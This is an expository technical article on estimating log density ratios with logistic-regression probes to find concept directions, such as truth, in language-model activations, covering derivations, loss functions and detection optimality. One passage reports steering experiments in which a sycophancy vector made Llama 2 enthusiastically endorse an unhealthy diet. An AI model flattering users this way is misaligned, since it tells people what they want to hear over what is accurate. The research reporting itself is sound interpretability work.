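# Density-ratio estimation by logistic regression for finding concept directions in neural network activations

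## Activations, concepts and labelled samples

Density-ratio estimation by logistic regression is a way to find directions in a neural network's activations that correspond to concepts, such as the truth of a statement or the politeness of a reply. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the network computes as it processes an input. A researcher records them for inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not, then fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, to tell the two groups apart. Up to a constant, the classifier estimates the logarithm of the ratio of an activation's probability density in the group with the concept to its density in the group without it. This logarithm can be used to score new activations, and the direction in which it increases fastest is a candidate for the concept's direction.

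Most recent work concerns large language models. Researchers want concept directions in these models partly to detect what a model represents internally and partly to change the text it generates.

### Activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which convert each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. The residual stream at a token position is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Within a layer, a component called attention carries information from one token position to another, so the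 vector at a late position can reflect all the text before it.

An activation x is the vector at one layer and one position. It has d entries, where d is the width of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues say this width is in the hundreds in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta often used in this literature, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A sentence of twelve tokens therefore yields 384 activations of 4,096 numbers each, one after each layer at each position.

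There is little reason to expect a single entry of the activation vector to stand for a concept such as truth or politeness. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual entries are in that sense an arbitrary choice of axes, so people look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries.

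### Positive and negative samples

The running example comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studies how LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark built their datasets from templates. One is "The city of [city] is in [country]", with a right or wrong country, and another gives 1,980 comparisons of the form "x is larger than y". Activations from the true statements are the N+ positive samples, and activations from the false statements are the N- negative samples.

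Someone still has to choose a layer and a token position. A common choice of position is the last token because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, attention has by then had access to all the preceding text. Marks and Tegmark chose theirs by experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two statements already marked true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a blank for the verdict. They then reran the prompt, replacing the activation at a single layer and position with the one from a prompt that named Toronto instead, which makes the statement true. If the swap pushed the output from FALSE towards TRUE, the verdict depended on something in that activation. The swap mattered at the city name, at the statement's last word and closing punctuation, and at the position where the model produces its answer.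 For this model they chose the punctuation mark at layer 15 over the last word, whose activations sometimes clustered by the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, lay together whether they were true or not.

The labelled samples also define the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made this a principle in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. In their work on image classifiers, "striped" meant whatever distinguished a collection of striped images from a collection of random ones. This approach needs no technical definition of stripes, and some of their experiments used as few as 30 images. But any other difference between the two collections also becomes part of the definition. In the city statements, the true ones also tend to be more probable as text. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that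 LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it, so a direction fitted to those statements alone could be a direction for probable text. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", for which the correlation is -0.63, and a separate set of nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings.

Pairing the samples removes some of these differences. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question produced a positive and a negative prompt, identical except for the answer letter at the end, where they recorded the activation. Subtracting the negative activation from the positive cancels the effects of topic and wording. The effect of the letter remains within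 each pair, and they found that activations separate by "A" and "B" as well as by behaviour.

### Densities

The samples are drawn from two larger populations, the activations that true statements of this kind would produce and those that false ones would produce. Each population is described by a probability density, a non-negative function whose integral over any region is the probability that a random draw lands in that region. In one dimension, it is the smooth curve that a histogram approaches as the number of samples grows and the bars get narrower. The density of the positive population is p+, and that of the negative population is p-. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem the same way, with two distributions observed only through independent samples.

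A histogram is infeasible at the widths of real models. Cutting each of 4,096 axes in half makes 2^4096 cells, roughly 10^1233, and a dataset of a few thousand statements would leave nearly all of them empty. The samples are also spread unevenly. Dalili and colleagues measured the lengths of last-token activations in four models and found that, at a given layer, the standard deviation of the length was only a few per cent of its mean, so the activations lie close to the surface of a sphere. The two populations may also overlap heavily. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) saw this in *Inference-Time Intervention* when they plotted activations for truthful and false answers along the two directions that best separated them.

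The relevant quantity for a concept is the log density ratio, log p+(x)/p-(x), which compares the densities at a point x. It is positive where x is more probable among the positive samples than among the negative ones, zero where the densities are equal, and negative elsewhere. The ratio depends on the model, layer, position and statements, because all four shape the populations.

### Linear probes and the logistic model

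A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict a label, without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term for their classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system.

The usual probe for a concept that is either present or absent is logistic regression. It has a weight vector w with d entries and a single number b, the bias, and it assigns to each activation the probability

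P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·x + b)).

The dot product w·x multiplies each entry of x by the matching weight and adds the results. The sum w·x + b can be any real number, and the formula maps it to a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88 and -2 gives about 0.12. The sum equals the logit, or log odds, of the probability P, which is log(P/(1 - P)). Adding 1 to the logit multiplies the odds of "positive" by e, about 2.72.

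To fit w and b, one labels the positive samples 1 and the negative samples 0 and minimises the log loss. A positive sample contributes -log P(positive | x), and a negative sample contributes -log(1 - P(positive | x)). A true statement to which the probe assigns probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more. No formula gives the best w and b directly, so they are found by numerical search. Because the problem is convex, the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one, as Alain and Bengio note. People often add a penalty on the size of the weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does so after rescaling every entry of the activations to mean zero and unit variance.

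The points where w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, on which the probe gives both labels equal probability. The vector w, called the logistic direction, is perpendicular to this hyperplane and points to the positive side. A simpler alternative is the mean-difference direction, δ, which is the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones and requires no fitting.

Probe accuracy varies widely within one network. Li and colleagues fitted a separate logistic probe to each attention head of LLaMA-7B (each layer has many attention heads working in parallel). They used 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and kept a fifth for validation. Many probes did no better than guessing, while the best classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly.

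### Concepts as directions

Fitting a linear probe makes most sense if concepts correspond to directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses is a direction. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is that at least some features are directions. Many examples support it, including sentiment, grammatical gender and the latitude of places, but it is nearly impossible to refute, because even if one concept is not a direction, others still could be.

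How well a linear probe works can depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes on the same network for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Partly for such reasons, Lee and colleagues hold that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations count as the same.

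### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

That family includes two easily confused claims, that a linear probe can measure a concept and that adding a vector to the activations can change it. Kiho Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that a suitable choice of geometry unifies the two, but, as Lee and colleagues stress, the proof covers only a model's last layer. Most probes and interventions are applied to the middle layers.

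Changing activations while a model runs is called steering. The simplest form adds a direction v, scaled by a multiplier α, to the activation x at a chosen layer as the model generates text, so that x becomes x + αv. Panickssery and colleagues used the mean difference over their question pairs as v. When they asked Llama 2 7B about eating only dessert for every meal, adding twice the sycophancy vector at layer 13 produced enthusiastic agreement, and subtracting the same amount produced polite nutritional advice. If α is too large, the quality of the text degrades.

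Being able to read a concept from a network's activations does not guarantee being able to steer the network with it. Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained image classifier, and the error in recognising handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through its random layers, although the network had not yet learned to use the digits. In a trained model, LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues found a 40% difference between probe accuracy and the accuracy of generated answers on TruthfulQA. In steering experiments on Llama 2 13B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 to raise the average probability of "corrigible" answers, those that accept correction by humans, from 0.57 to 0.83. The same procedure with the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it.

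### From probes to density ratios

Alain and Bengio used probes in 2016 to measure what information a layer makes available. Kim and colleagues later named the probe's weight vector a concept activation vector and calculated how much a small step along it would change a classifier's output, for example to measure how much "striped" matters to "zebra". In 2023, Li and colleagues published inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts activations in selected attention heads during text generation. The probe's weight vector was one of the directions they tried. Later that year, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which shifts the residual stream along the mean difference. The density-ratio interpretation became explicit in 2026, when Zhao, Sun and colleagues, in *ODESTEER*, interpreted both the mean difference and the logistic probe as estimates of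 a log density ratio under different assumptions, and Dalili and colleagues argued that many existing steering methods implicitly optimise that ratio.

The mean difference runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. The logistic direction is harder to interpret, because the log loss that its weight vector minimises depends only on how well the predicted probabilities match the labels. The two directions can differ. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average over layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 (an angle of about 37 degrees) in Qwen, where the positive and negative activations were harder to separate.

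## How a classifier recovers the log density ratio

Bayes' rule relates the probabilities a probe predicts to the densities of the two populations. By this rule, the logit differs from the log density ratio by a constant that depends only on how many samples of each kind the researcher collected.

### From class probabilities to densities

Suppose a researcher pools the N+ positive and N- negative activations and draws one at random. Positive activations land near a point x in proportion to N+ p+(x), and negative ones in proportion to N- p-(x). The probability that an activation found near x is positive is therefore

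P(positive | x) = N+ p+(x) / (N+ p+(x) + N- p-(x)).

This is Bayes' rule. The probability of "negative" has the same denominator, with N- p-(x) on top. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator and leaves the odds:

P(positive | x) / P(negative | x) = (N+/N-) × (p+(x)/p-(x)).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

logit P(positive | x) = log p+(x)/p-(x) + log(N+/N-).

The log density ratio at x is therefore the logit of the true class probability plus log(N-/N+). Zhao and colleagues estimate it this way in ODESTEER, using a classifier they fit with scikit-learn, a standard Python library.

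The derivation holds for densities of any shape in any number of dimensions. It does not even need densities in the ordinary sense. If activations lay exactly on the surface of a sphere, neither population would have a density over the full d-dimensional space, because the surface has no volume. The ratio would still exist. Hines and Miles (2026), in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, define it through any base measure that the two populations share, such as area on the sphere, and the choice of measure does not affect the ratio. Rescaling the entries of the activations also leaves the ratio unchanged, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. However, rescaling does change the weights of a linear classifier. If an entry is divided by 10, its weight has to grow tenfold to produce the same logit.

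### Why the log loss finds the class probability

Nobody observes the true class probability, but minimising the log loss recovers it from the labels. Consider a single point x, write η for the true probability that an activation there is positive, and let q be the probability that the classifier assigns. A fraction η of the samples at x contribute -log q to the loss, and the rest contribute -log(1 - q), so the expected loss at x is

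L(q) = -η log q - (1 - η) log(1 - q).

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is (q - η)/(q(1 - q)). This is negative when q is below η and positive when q is above it, so the loss has its minimum at q = η. If η is 0.7, for example, the expected loss is 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument with the logit, a, in place of the probability. The derivative of the expected loss is then 1/(1 + e^-a) - η. It increases with a and crosses zero once, at a = log(η/(1 - η)), so the best logit is unique. The paper's two populations contribute equally to the training data, so log(N+/N-) is zero and the best logit equals the log density ratio.

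The expected loss over the population is the average of the losses at individual points, so a classifier that can choose its probability separately at every point minimizes it by choosing η everywhere. Adding log(N-/N+) to this unrestricted classifier's logit gives the log density ratio.

### Unequal numbers of samples

A one-dimensional example shows how much the constant matters. Let the positive activations follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the negative ones a normal distribution with mean -1 and variance 1. The normalising factors of the two densities cancel, and

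log p+(x)/p-(x) = -(x - 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x.

Now suppose the researcher has 100 positive samples and 900 negative ones. The best classifier has the logit 2x + log(100/900), or 2x - 2.20. At x = 0.5 the density ratio is e^1, so the activation is 2.7 times as probable among positive samples as among negative ones. But the logit there is -1.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.23, so the classifier would label the activation negative. Negative samples are nine times as numerous, so about three of every four activations near 0.5 in the pooled data are negative.

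The classifier's probability reaches one half at x = 1.10, but the densities are equal at x = 0. A threshold of 1.10 misses 54% of the positive samples and wrongly flags 1.8% of the negative ones, while a threshold of 0 gives an error rate of 16% on both. On data with the same one-to-nine mixture, the higher threshold makes fewer mistakes in total, about 70 per thousand samples against 159. But the mixture in a concept dataset usually reflects how many examples someone chose to write, and there is little reason to expect the same mixture in the texts on which people later use the probe.

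Balanced class weights correct for the mixture before fitting instead of after. They multiply each sample's loss by a number inversely proportional to the size of its class. Hines and Miles use N/N+ for a positive sample and N/N- for a negative one, where N is the total number of samples. In the example, each positive sample gets a weight of 10 and each negative sample about 1.11, so each class has a total weight of 1,000. The fitted logit then estimates the log density ratio directly. Adding log(N-/N+) as well would correct twice and make every score in this example 2.20 too high.

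The gradient of the best classifier's logit is the gradient of log p+ minus the gradient of log p-, whatever N+ and N- are, because log(N+/N-) is a constant and has zero gradient. In the example, this gradient is 2 with or without the correction. The number of samples in each class therefore affects the threshold but not the estimated direction in which the log density ratio rises, at least as long as the classifier can represent the true ratio.

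### What a linear classifier assumes

Almost no two samples have exactly the same activation, so a classifier that could choose any probability at any point would assign 1 to every positive training sample and 0 to every negative one. Its training loss would be zero, but its estimated log ratios would be infinite. The classifier therefore has to be restricted, and logistic regression does this by requiring the logit to have the form w·x + b.

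Putting this form into the result from Bayes' rule shows what it assumes. The logistic model can be exactly right only if

p+(x) = p-(x) exp(a + w·x),

where a = b + log(N-/N+). In words, the positive density must be the negative density multiplied by a factor that changes exponentially along w and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. Qin (1998), in *Inferences for case-control and semiparametric two-sample density ratio models*, worked out statistical methods for this model. It is "semiparametric" because a finite list of numbers, a and w, describes the ratio while p- may have any shape. The number a follows from the rest: since p+ has to integrate to 1, e^-a must equal the average of exp(w·x) over the negative population.

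In the one-dimensional example, a is 0 and w is 2. Two Gaussian populations with different means and the same covariance matrix always satisfy the condition, but neither population needs to be Gaussian. Zhao and colleagues describe probes as estimating the ratio without strong distributional assumptions. That is a fair description of what the model assumes about p- on its own, but the tilt is still a strong assumption about how the two populations differ.

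An example with clusters shows how strong the assumption of a linear log density ratio is. Suppose the negative activations form several round Gaussian clusters of equal width, one for each country in the statements. Multiplying their density by exp(w·x) moves every cluster by the same amount along w and makes the clusters further along w more frequent. If each country appears equally often among the true and the false statements, the shift may match the data, but the cluster frequencies will not unless all the clusters start at the same position along w.

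A linear classifier fails completely when the populations differ in spread but not in location. Suppose there are equal numbers of positive and negative activations, both normally distributed with mean 0, but with standard deviations of 2 and 1 respectively. The log density ratio is 3x²/8 - log 2. An activation is about 15 times as probable among the positive samples at x = 3 or x = -3, and half as probable at x = 0. Because the problem is symmetric about zero, the best linear classifier has w = 0 and assigns a probability of 0.5 to everything. Adding x² as a second input would make the classifier exact, but for activations with 4,096 entries, the same approach would add about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products.

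When the tilt does not hold exactly, logistic regression still finds the linear logit with the lowest expected log loss. The amount by which this loss exceeds that of the unrestricted classifier is the average over the pooled population of

η log(η/q) + (1 - η) log((1 - η)/(1 - q)),

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the assigned probability q is from the true one. For small errors it is close to η(1 - η)/2 times the squared error in the logit. The factor η(1 - η) is 0.25 where the classes are equally likely and 0.0099 where η is 0.99. An error of a given size in the log ratio therefore counts about 25 times as much at the first kind of point as at the second. The fitted w mostly describes how the log ratio changes where samples are plentiful and the two populations overlap.

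When the true log ratio is not linear, the class proportions used in the fit can change the direction of w. Balancing the class weights, for example, changes the pooled population and therefore the regions where errors count most. Adding a constant after the fit never changes w.

The fitted weights also satisfy a condition on averages, whether or not the tilt holds. At the minimum of an unpenalised fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is zero. The average of all the activations, positive and negative, each weighted by its predicted probability of being positive, therefore equals the mean of the positive activations. So the logistic direction depends on the class means, but through the predicted probabilities at every sample.

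### One ratio instead of two densities

Estimating p+ and p- separately and dividing, instead of training a classifier, can turn small errors in the denominator into large errors in the ratio. If p- is 0.001 at some point and the estimate is 0.002, the estimated ratio is half what it should be, although the density is off by only 0.001. Hines and Miles describe a well-known case from causal inference, where analysts weight each treated person by one over the estimated probability of treatment. When that probability is close to zero, a small error in the estimate can produce an extreme weight.

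The ratio can also be a much simpler function than either density, because whatever the two populations have in common cancels. Split the activation into a part u, whose distribution depends on whether the statement is true, and a remainder v, which varies in the same way for true and false statements once u is known. Each density is the density of u times the density of v given u. The second factor is the same in both, so

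p+(u, v)/p-(u, v) = p+(u)/p-(u).

A model of either density has to describe everything in v, which may include the city, the length of the statement and its punctuation, but a model of the ratio doesn't have to describe any of these. Even a Gaussian model of one population of 4,096-entry activations needs about 8.4 million parameters for its covariance matrix alone, while a linear log ratio needs 4,097 in total.

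Simulations by Hines and Miles mostly support direct estimation. They generated datasets with 20 predictors and 2,000 training observations and estimated the ratio needed to predict the average outcome if everybody received a treatment. Training a neural network to predict who was treated, then dividing by its probabilities, gave a median mean absolute error in the ratio of 0.67 over 100 datasets. Neural networks that learned the ratio directly had median errors between 0.21 and 0.26, depending on the loss. A second experiment shifted everyone's dose of a treatment slightly, and the true ratio was mostly between 0.8 and 1.2. There, dividing two kernel density estimates (a kind of smoothed histogram) produced the smallest bias in the final causal estimate, although the neural networks still estimated the ratio itself more accurately. Twenty predictors are far fewer than the thousands of entries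 in an activation.

The number of dimensions still matters when the ratio is estimated directly. Jiao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a neural network that learns the ratio from m samples in d dimensions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the relevant term shrinks as m^(-β/(2β + d)), where β measures how smooth the log ratio is. With β = 1 and d = 4,096, halving this term takes 2^4098 times as many samples. The bound is a worst case over all functions of that smoothness, and real ratios may be far easier to learn. A linear probe avoids this problem mainly because it assumes the shape of the log ratio instead of learning it. Jiao and colleagues also stress that the ratio reflects every difference between two populations, including differences in entries unrelated to what the researcher wants to predict. Confounds such as the higher text probability of the true city statements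 therefore stay in the ratio.

The density ratio is hardest to estimate where one population is nearly absent. The ratio is infinite where p- is zero and p+ is not, but estimates can be poor even where p- is positive. In *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, Xu, Wei and Ma (2025) drew 1,000 samples from each of two one-dimensional normal distributions and trained a small neural network to estimate the ratio. The estimate could fall far below the true value where the denominator was close to zero and the numerator was still appreciable.

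The log loss only weakly penalises errors in extreme log ratios. With equal numbers of positive and negative samples in the earlier example, the true log ratio at x = 6 is 12 and the class probability is 0.999994. A classifier that assigned 0.99 there would imply a log ratio of only 4.6, but its expected loss at that point would be just 0.01 above the minimum. A linear logit extrapolates the line 2x to such points from the region where it has data. This is correct here only because the true log ratio is linear. If a hyperplane perfectly separates the two classes in the training data, unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution.

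Xu and colleagues replace the ordinary density ratio with the relative density ratio, p+(x) divided by the average of p+(x) and p-(x), which always lies between 0 and 2. When the classes are the same size, this equals twice P(positive | x). The class probability therefore contains the same information as the log density ratio, but in a bounded form. When it is converted back to a log ratio, large estimates are the least reliable.

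### Which losses identify the ratio

The log loss is one of several losses from which one can recover the class probability. Drnevich, Jiggins and Cranmer (2025), in *Quasiprobabilistic Density Ratio Estimation with a Reverse Engineered Classification Loss Function*, derive a general condition. Suppose a classifier outputs a score s, and a positive sample adds f(s) to the loss while a negative sample adds g(s). The expected loss at x is ηf(s) + (1 - η)g(s). Setting its derivative to zero gives

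η/(1 - η) = -g'(s)/f'(s).

The best score determines the odds if the right-hand side takes a different value for every s. Multiplying the odds by N-/N+ then gives the density ratio. The table shows the results for five common losses.

| Loss | Positive sample adds | Negative sample adds | Best score at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (s is the logit) | log(1 + e^-s) | log(1 + e^s) | log(η/(1 - η)) |
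| Squared loss (labels 1 and 0) | (1 - s)² | s² | η |
| Exponential loss | e^-s | e^s | half of log(η/(1 - η)) |
| Squared hinge loss | max(0, 1 - s)² | max(0, 1 + s)² | 2η - 1 |
| Hinge loss | max(0, 1 - s) | max(0, 1 + s) | 1 if η is above 0.5, -1 if below |

For the first four losses, a formula converts the best score back into η. The lecture slides *The hidden talents of logistic regression* give these conversions for the logistic, exponential and squared hinge losses. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has no such formula. Its expected value between s = -1 and s = 1 is 1 + s(1 - 2η), a straight line in s, so the minimum is at one of those two endpoints. The best score is therefore 1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99. A support vector machine may well find a direction close to the logistic one, but the size of its score does not estimate how strongly an activation indicates the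 positive class.

Minimizing squared loss also recovers the class probability, but a linear function is an awkward model of a probability. In the example with means 1 and -1 and equal class sizes, η is an S-shaped function of x that no straight line matches, while the logit is exactly 2x. A straight line fitted to the labels also goes below 0 and above 1 for extreme activations, where the log odds are undefined. Log loss with a linear logit is the natural choice when one expects the log density ratio to be roughly linear.

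### Earlier uses and other estimators

Statisticians used this relation long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In a case-control study, epidemiologists choose how many people with and without a disease to recruit, so the share of patients in the data does not show how common the disease is. Prentice and Pyke showed in 1979 that ordinary logistic regression on such data still gives valid estimates of the effects of risk factors, because the recruitment proportions change only the intercept. Similarly, a researcher's choice to write 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements affects only the intercept.

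Qin and others later treated the tilt as a model of two densities in its own right. *Semiparametric regression in testicular germ cell data* (2010) lists its uses up to that time, including AIDS vaccine trials, mortality prediction, the detection of disease clusters and a 1997 method by Qin and Zhang for checking whether a logistic model fits. The model also helps estimate the densities themselves, because if p+ is a tilted copy of p-, the samples from one population carry information about the other. Cheng and Chu used this in *Semiparametric density estimation under a two-sample density ratio model* (2004) to construct a density estimate with a smaller large-sample variance than general nonparametric estimates have.

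In other fields the second set of samples is artificial. Particle physicists can simulate collisions under two theories but cannot write down the resulting densities, so they train a classifier on the simulated events and convert its output into a ratio. Drnevich and colleagues note that this is called the "likelihood ratio trick". Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, uses the same method to estimate the density of real data. It trains a logistic classifier to tell the data from noise that the researcher generates from a known density. Adding the known log p- to the estimated log ratio gives an estimate of log p+, without having to compute the constant that makes the density integrate to 1.

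Machine-learning researchers also developed methods that fit the ratio without treating the problem as classification. Let r(x) be the true ratio p+(x)/p-(x) and s(x) an estimate of it. Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), from 2009, minimises the average squared error of s over the negative population, which can be done without knowing r. When the square is expanded, the r² term does not depend on s and can be dropped. The only other term containing r is the average of r(x)s(x) over the negative population, which equals the average of s(x) over the positive population because r multiplied by p- is p+. LSIF therefore minimises half the average of s² over the negative samples minus the average of s over the positive samples. The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), from 2007, maximises the average of log s over the positive samples while keeping the average of s over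 the negative samples equal to 1.

Gutmann and Hirayama in 2011 and Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori in 2012 brought such methods into one framework, based on Bregman divergences. One chooses a convex function F and measures the error of an estimate s of the true ratio r by

F(r) - F(s) - F'(s)(r - s),

the gap at r between F and the line that touches it at s. The gap is zero only if s = r. Choosing F(t) = t²/2 gives half the squared error, and so LSIF. Choosing t log t - t gives KLIEP, up to its constraint. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, then showed that KLIEP and LSIF are both class-probability estimation with particular losses. In the other direction, Menon and Ong proved that minimising essentially any class-probability loss minimises some Bregman divergence to the true ratio. For the log loss, F(t) is t log t - (1 + t) log(1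 + t).

With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, all these methods give the same answer. When the model is wrong or the data are few, their answers can differ because they weight errors differently. The weight on an error when the ratio is near t is the second derivative of F, which is 1 for least squares, 1/t for KLIEP and 1/(t(1 + t)) for the log loss. Under the log loss, this weight falls by a factor of 1,000 between a ratio of 0.1 and a ratio of 10. This is a drawback for anyone who needs accurate large ratios, for instance to use them as weights. But estimates of large ratios are also the noisiest, and Hines and Miles suspect that least squares overfits them. In their treatment simulation, the bias of a neural network's final estimate was 0.078 with least squares and 0.039 with the log loss. For boosted decision trees, it was 0.24 with least squares and 0.12 with the log loss.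 They recommend the log loss, or the related Itakura-Saito loss, when large ratios are likely. The choice of loss had no clear effect where the true ratio stayed close to 1.

Errors in the log ratio are what matter for a concept score, and the log loss is no longer lopsided when errors are measured on that scale. A given error in the log ratio corresponds to an error in the ratio itself that is a hundred times as large at t = 10 as at t = 0.1. After this conversion, and with equal class weights, the log loss weights a small squared error in the log ratio at x in proportion to p+(x)p-(x)/(p+(x) + p-(x)), which stays the same if the two populations are swapped. Swapping the labels of the true and false statements therefore only reverses the sign of the logistic direction. Fitting a linear log ratio with KLIEP or least squares doesn't guarantee this, so the direction for "false" may not be the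 opposite of the direction for "true".

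## Using the log density ratio as a concept score

The log density ratio is a well-justified way to rank activations by how strongly they indicate a concept, because no other score computed from the same activation detects more positives for a given number of false alarms. This makes it better justified than the projection onto the mean difference, the closeness to a typical positive activation, or the density p+ itself.

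### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

A score can be turned into a detector by flagging every activation that scores above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of the positive population it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of the negative population it flags. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, a threshold on p+(x)/p-(x) gives the highest possible detection rate at any chosen false-positive rate.

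Flagging a small region around x adds p-(x) times its volume to the false-positive rate and p+(x) times its volume to the detection rate. The density ratio p+(x)/p-(x) is therefore the gain in detection rate per unit of false-positive rate, so the best plan is to flag the regions with the highest ratio first and stop at the ratio t where the false-positive rate reaches its limit. Any other plan with the same false-positive rate has to drop some of these regions and add outside regions that contribute the same amount to the false-positive rate. The dropped regions have ratios of at least t and the added ones have ratios of at most t, so the exchange cannot increase the detection rate.

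In the earlier example of two normal populations with means 1 and -1 and variance 1, the log density ratio is 2x. A detector that flags points above x = 1.33 has a false-positive rate of 1% and catches 37% of the positives. Scoring by p+ alone, which ranks points by closeness to the positive mean, catches only 7% at the same false-positive rate. Under p+, x = 2.5 and x = -0.5 get the same score because both lie 1.5 from the positive mean, but their log density ratios are 5 and -1.

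The lemma holds at every threshold, so the density ratio also has the highest possible AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random positive sample scores higher than a random negative one, and it is 0.92 in the example. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that if two Gaussian populations have the same covariance matrix, the log density ratio is linear in x, so no nonlinear score can have a higher AUROC than the best linear one.

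The density ratio, its logarithm, the class probability and the uncorrected logit all rank activations in the same order, so they make equally good detectors. According to *Optimal Symmetries in Binary Classification* (2024), a classifier is optimal at every error level if and only if it is a monotonic function of the ratio.

The lemma assumes known densities and covers only scores computed from the same activation. A detector with more information can do better. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe detected 43% of these conversations, while the best language model reading the text detected 55%.

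### Changes of coordinates

Rescaling the entries of the activations, or applying any other smooth and invertible transformation z = f(x), leaves the density ratio unchanged. The density of z equals the density of x multiplied by a factor (the Jacobian determinant of the inverse map) that accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. This factor is the same for both populations, so it cancels from the ratio, as Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) prove in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*.

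In the example, let z = e^x. At x = 1, the two densities are 0.399 and 0.054. Changing the coordinate to z divides both by 2.72, giving 0.147 and 0.020, so their ratio is still 7.4. The peak of a density can move, however. The positive density of x peaks at x = 1, but the positive density of z peaks at z = 1, which corresponds to x = 0. Which activation counts as the most typical therefore depends on the coordinate.

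The true ratio is invariant, but an estimate of it can change with the coordinates, because a log ratio that is linear in x may not be linear in z. Here it becomes 2 log z, which a linear probe on z cannot match. Choi and colleagues make use of this by training an invertible neural network that brings the two populations closer together and estimating the ratio in the new space. The gradient of the log ratio also changes with the coordinates, so a concept's direction depends on them even though its true score does not.

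A transformation that discards information, such as scaling every activation to length 1, can also change the ratio. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the effect of this scaling in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven language models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes performed almost as well on the rescaled activations as on the originals, and probes given only the original length stayed near chance. The length therefore contributes little to the score, at least for these concepts.

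The score can still differ between layers, because activations at two layers are usually not invertible functions of each other.

### Units of evidence

Although any increasing function of the ratio ranks activations equally well, the logarithm has a convenient unit. Like the logit, it is on the scale of log odds, so it can be added to whatever the log odds were before. If a fraction π of the activations in some new setting are positive, then

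log odds of "positive" = log(π/(1 - π)) + score.

Suppose a statement's activation has a score of 5, so the density ratio is about 148. If half of all statements are true, the probability that this one is true is 0.993. If only one in a thousand is true, the prior log odds are -6.9 and the probability drops to 0.13. A new base rate changes only this constant, so the probe needs no retraining as long as p+ and p- stay the same. If the false statements in the new setting are of a different kind, p- changes and the score is wrong for them.

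In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) apply the same sum to the beliefs they attribute to a language model. In their account, examples in the prompt contribute the log-likelihood ratio, and steering shifts the log prior odds.

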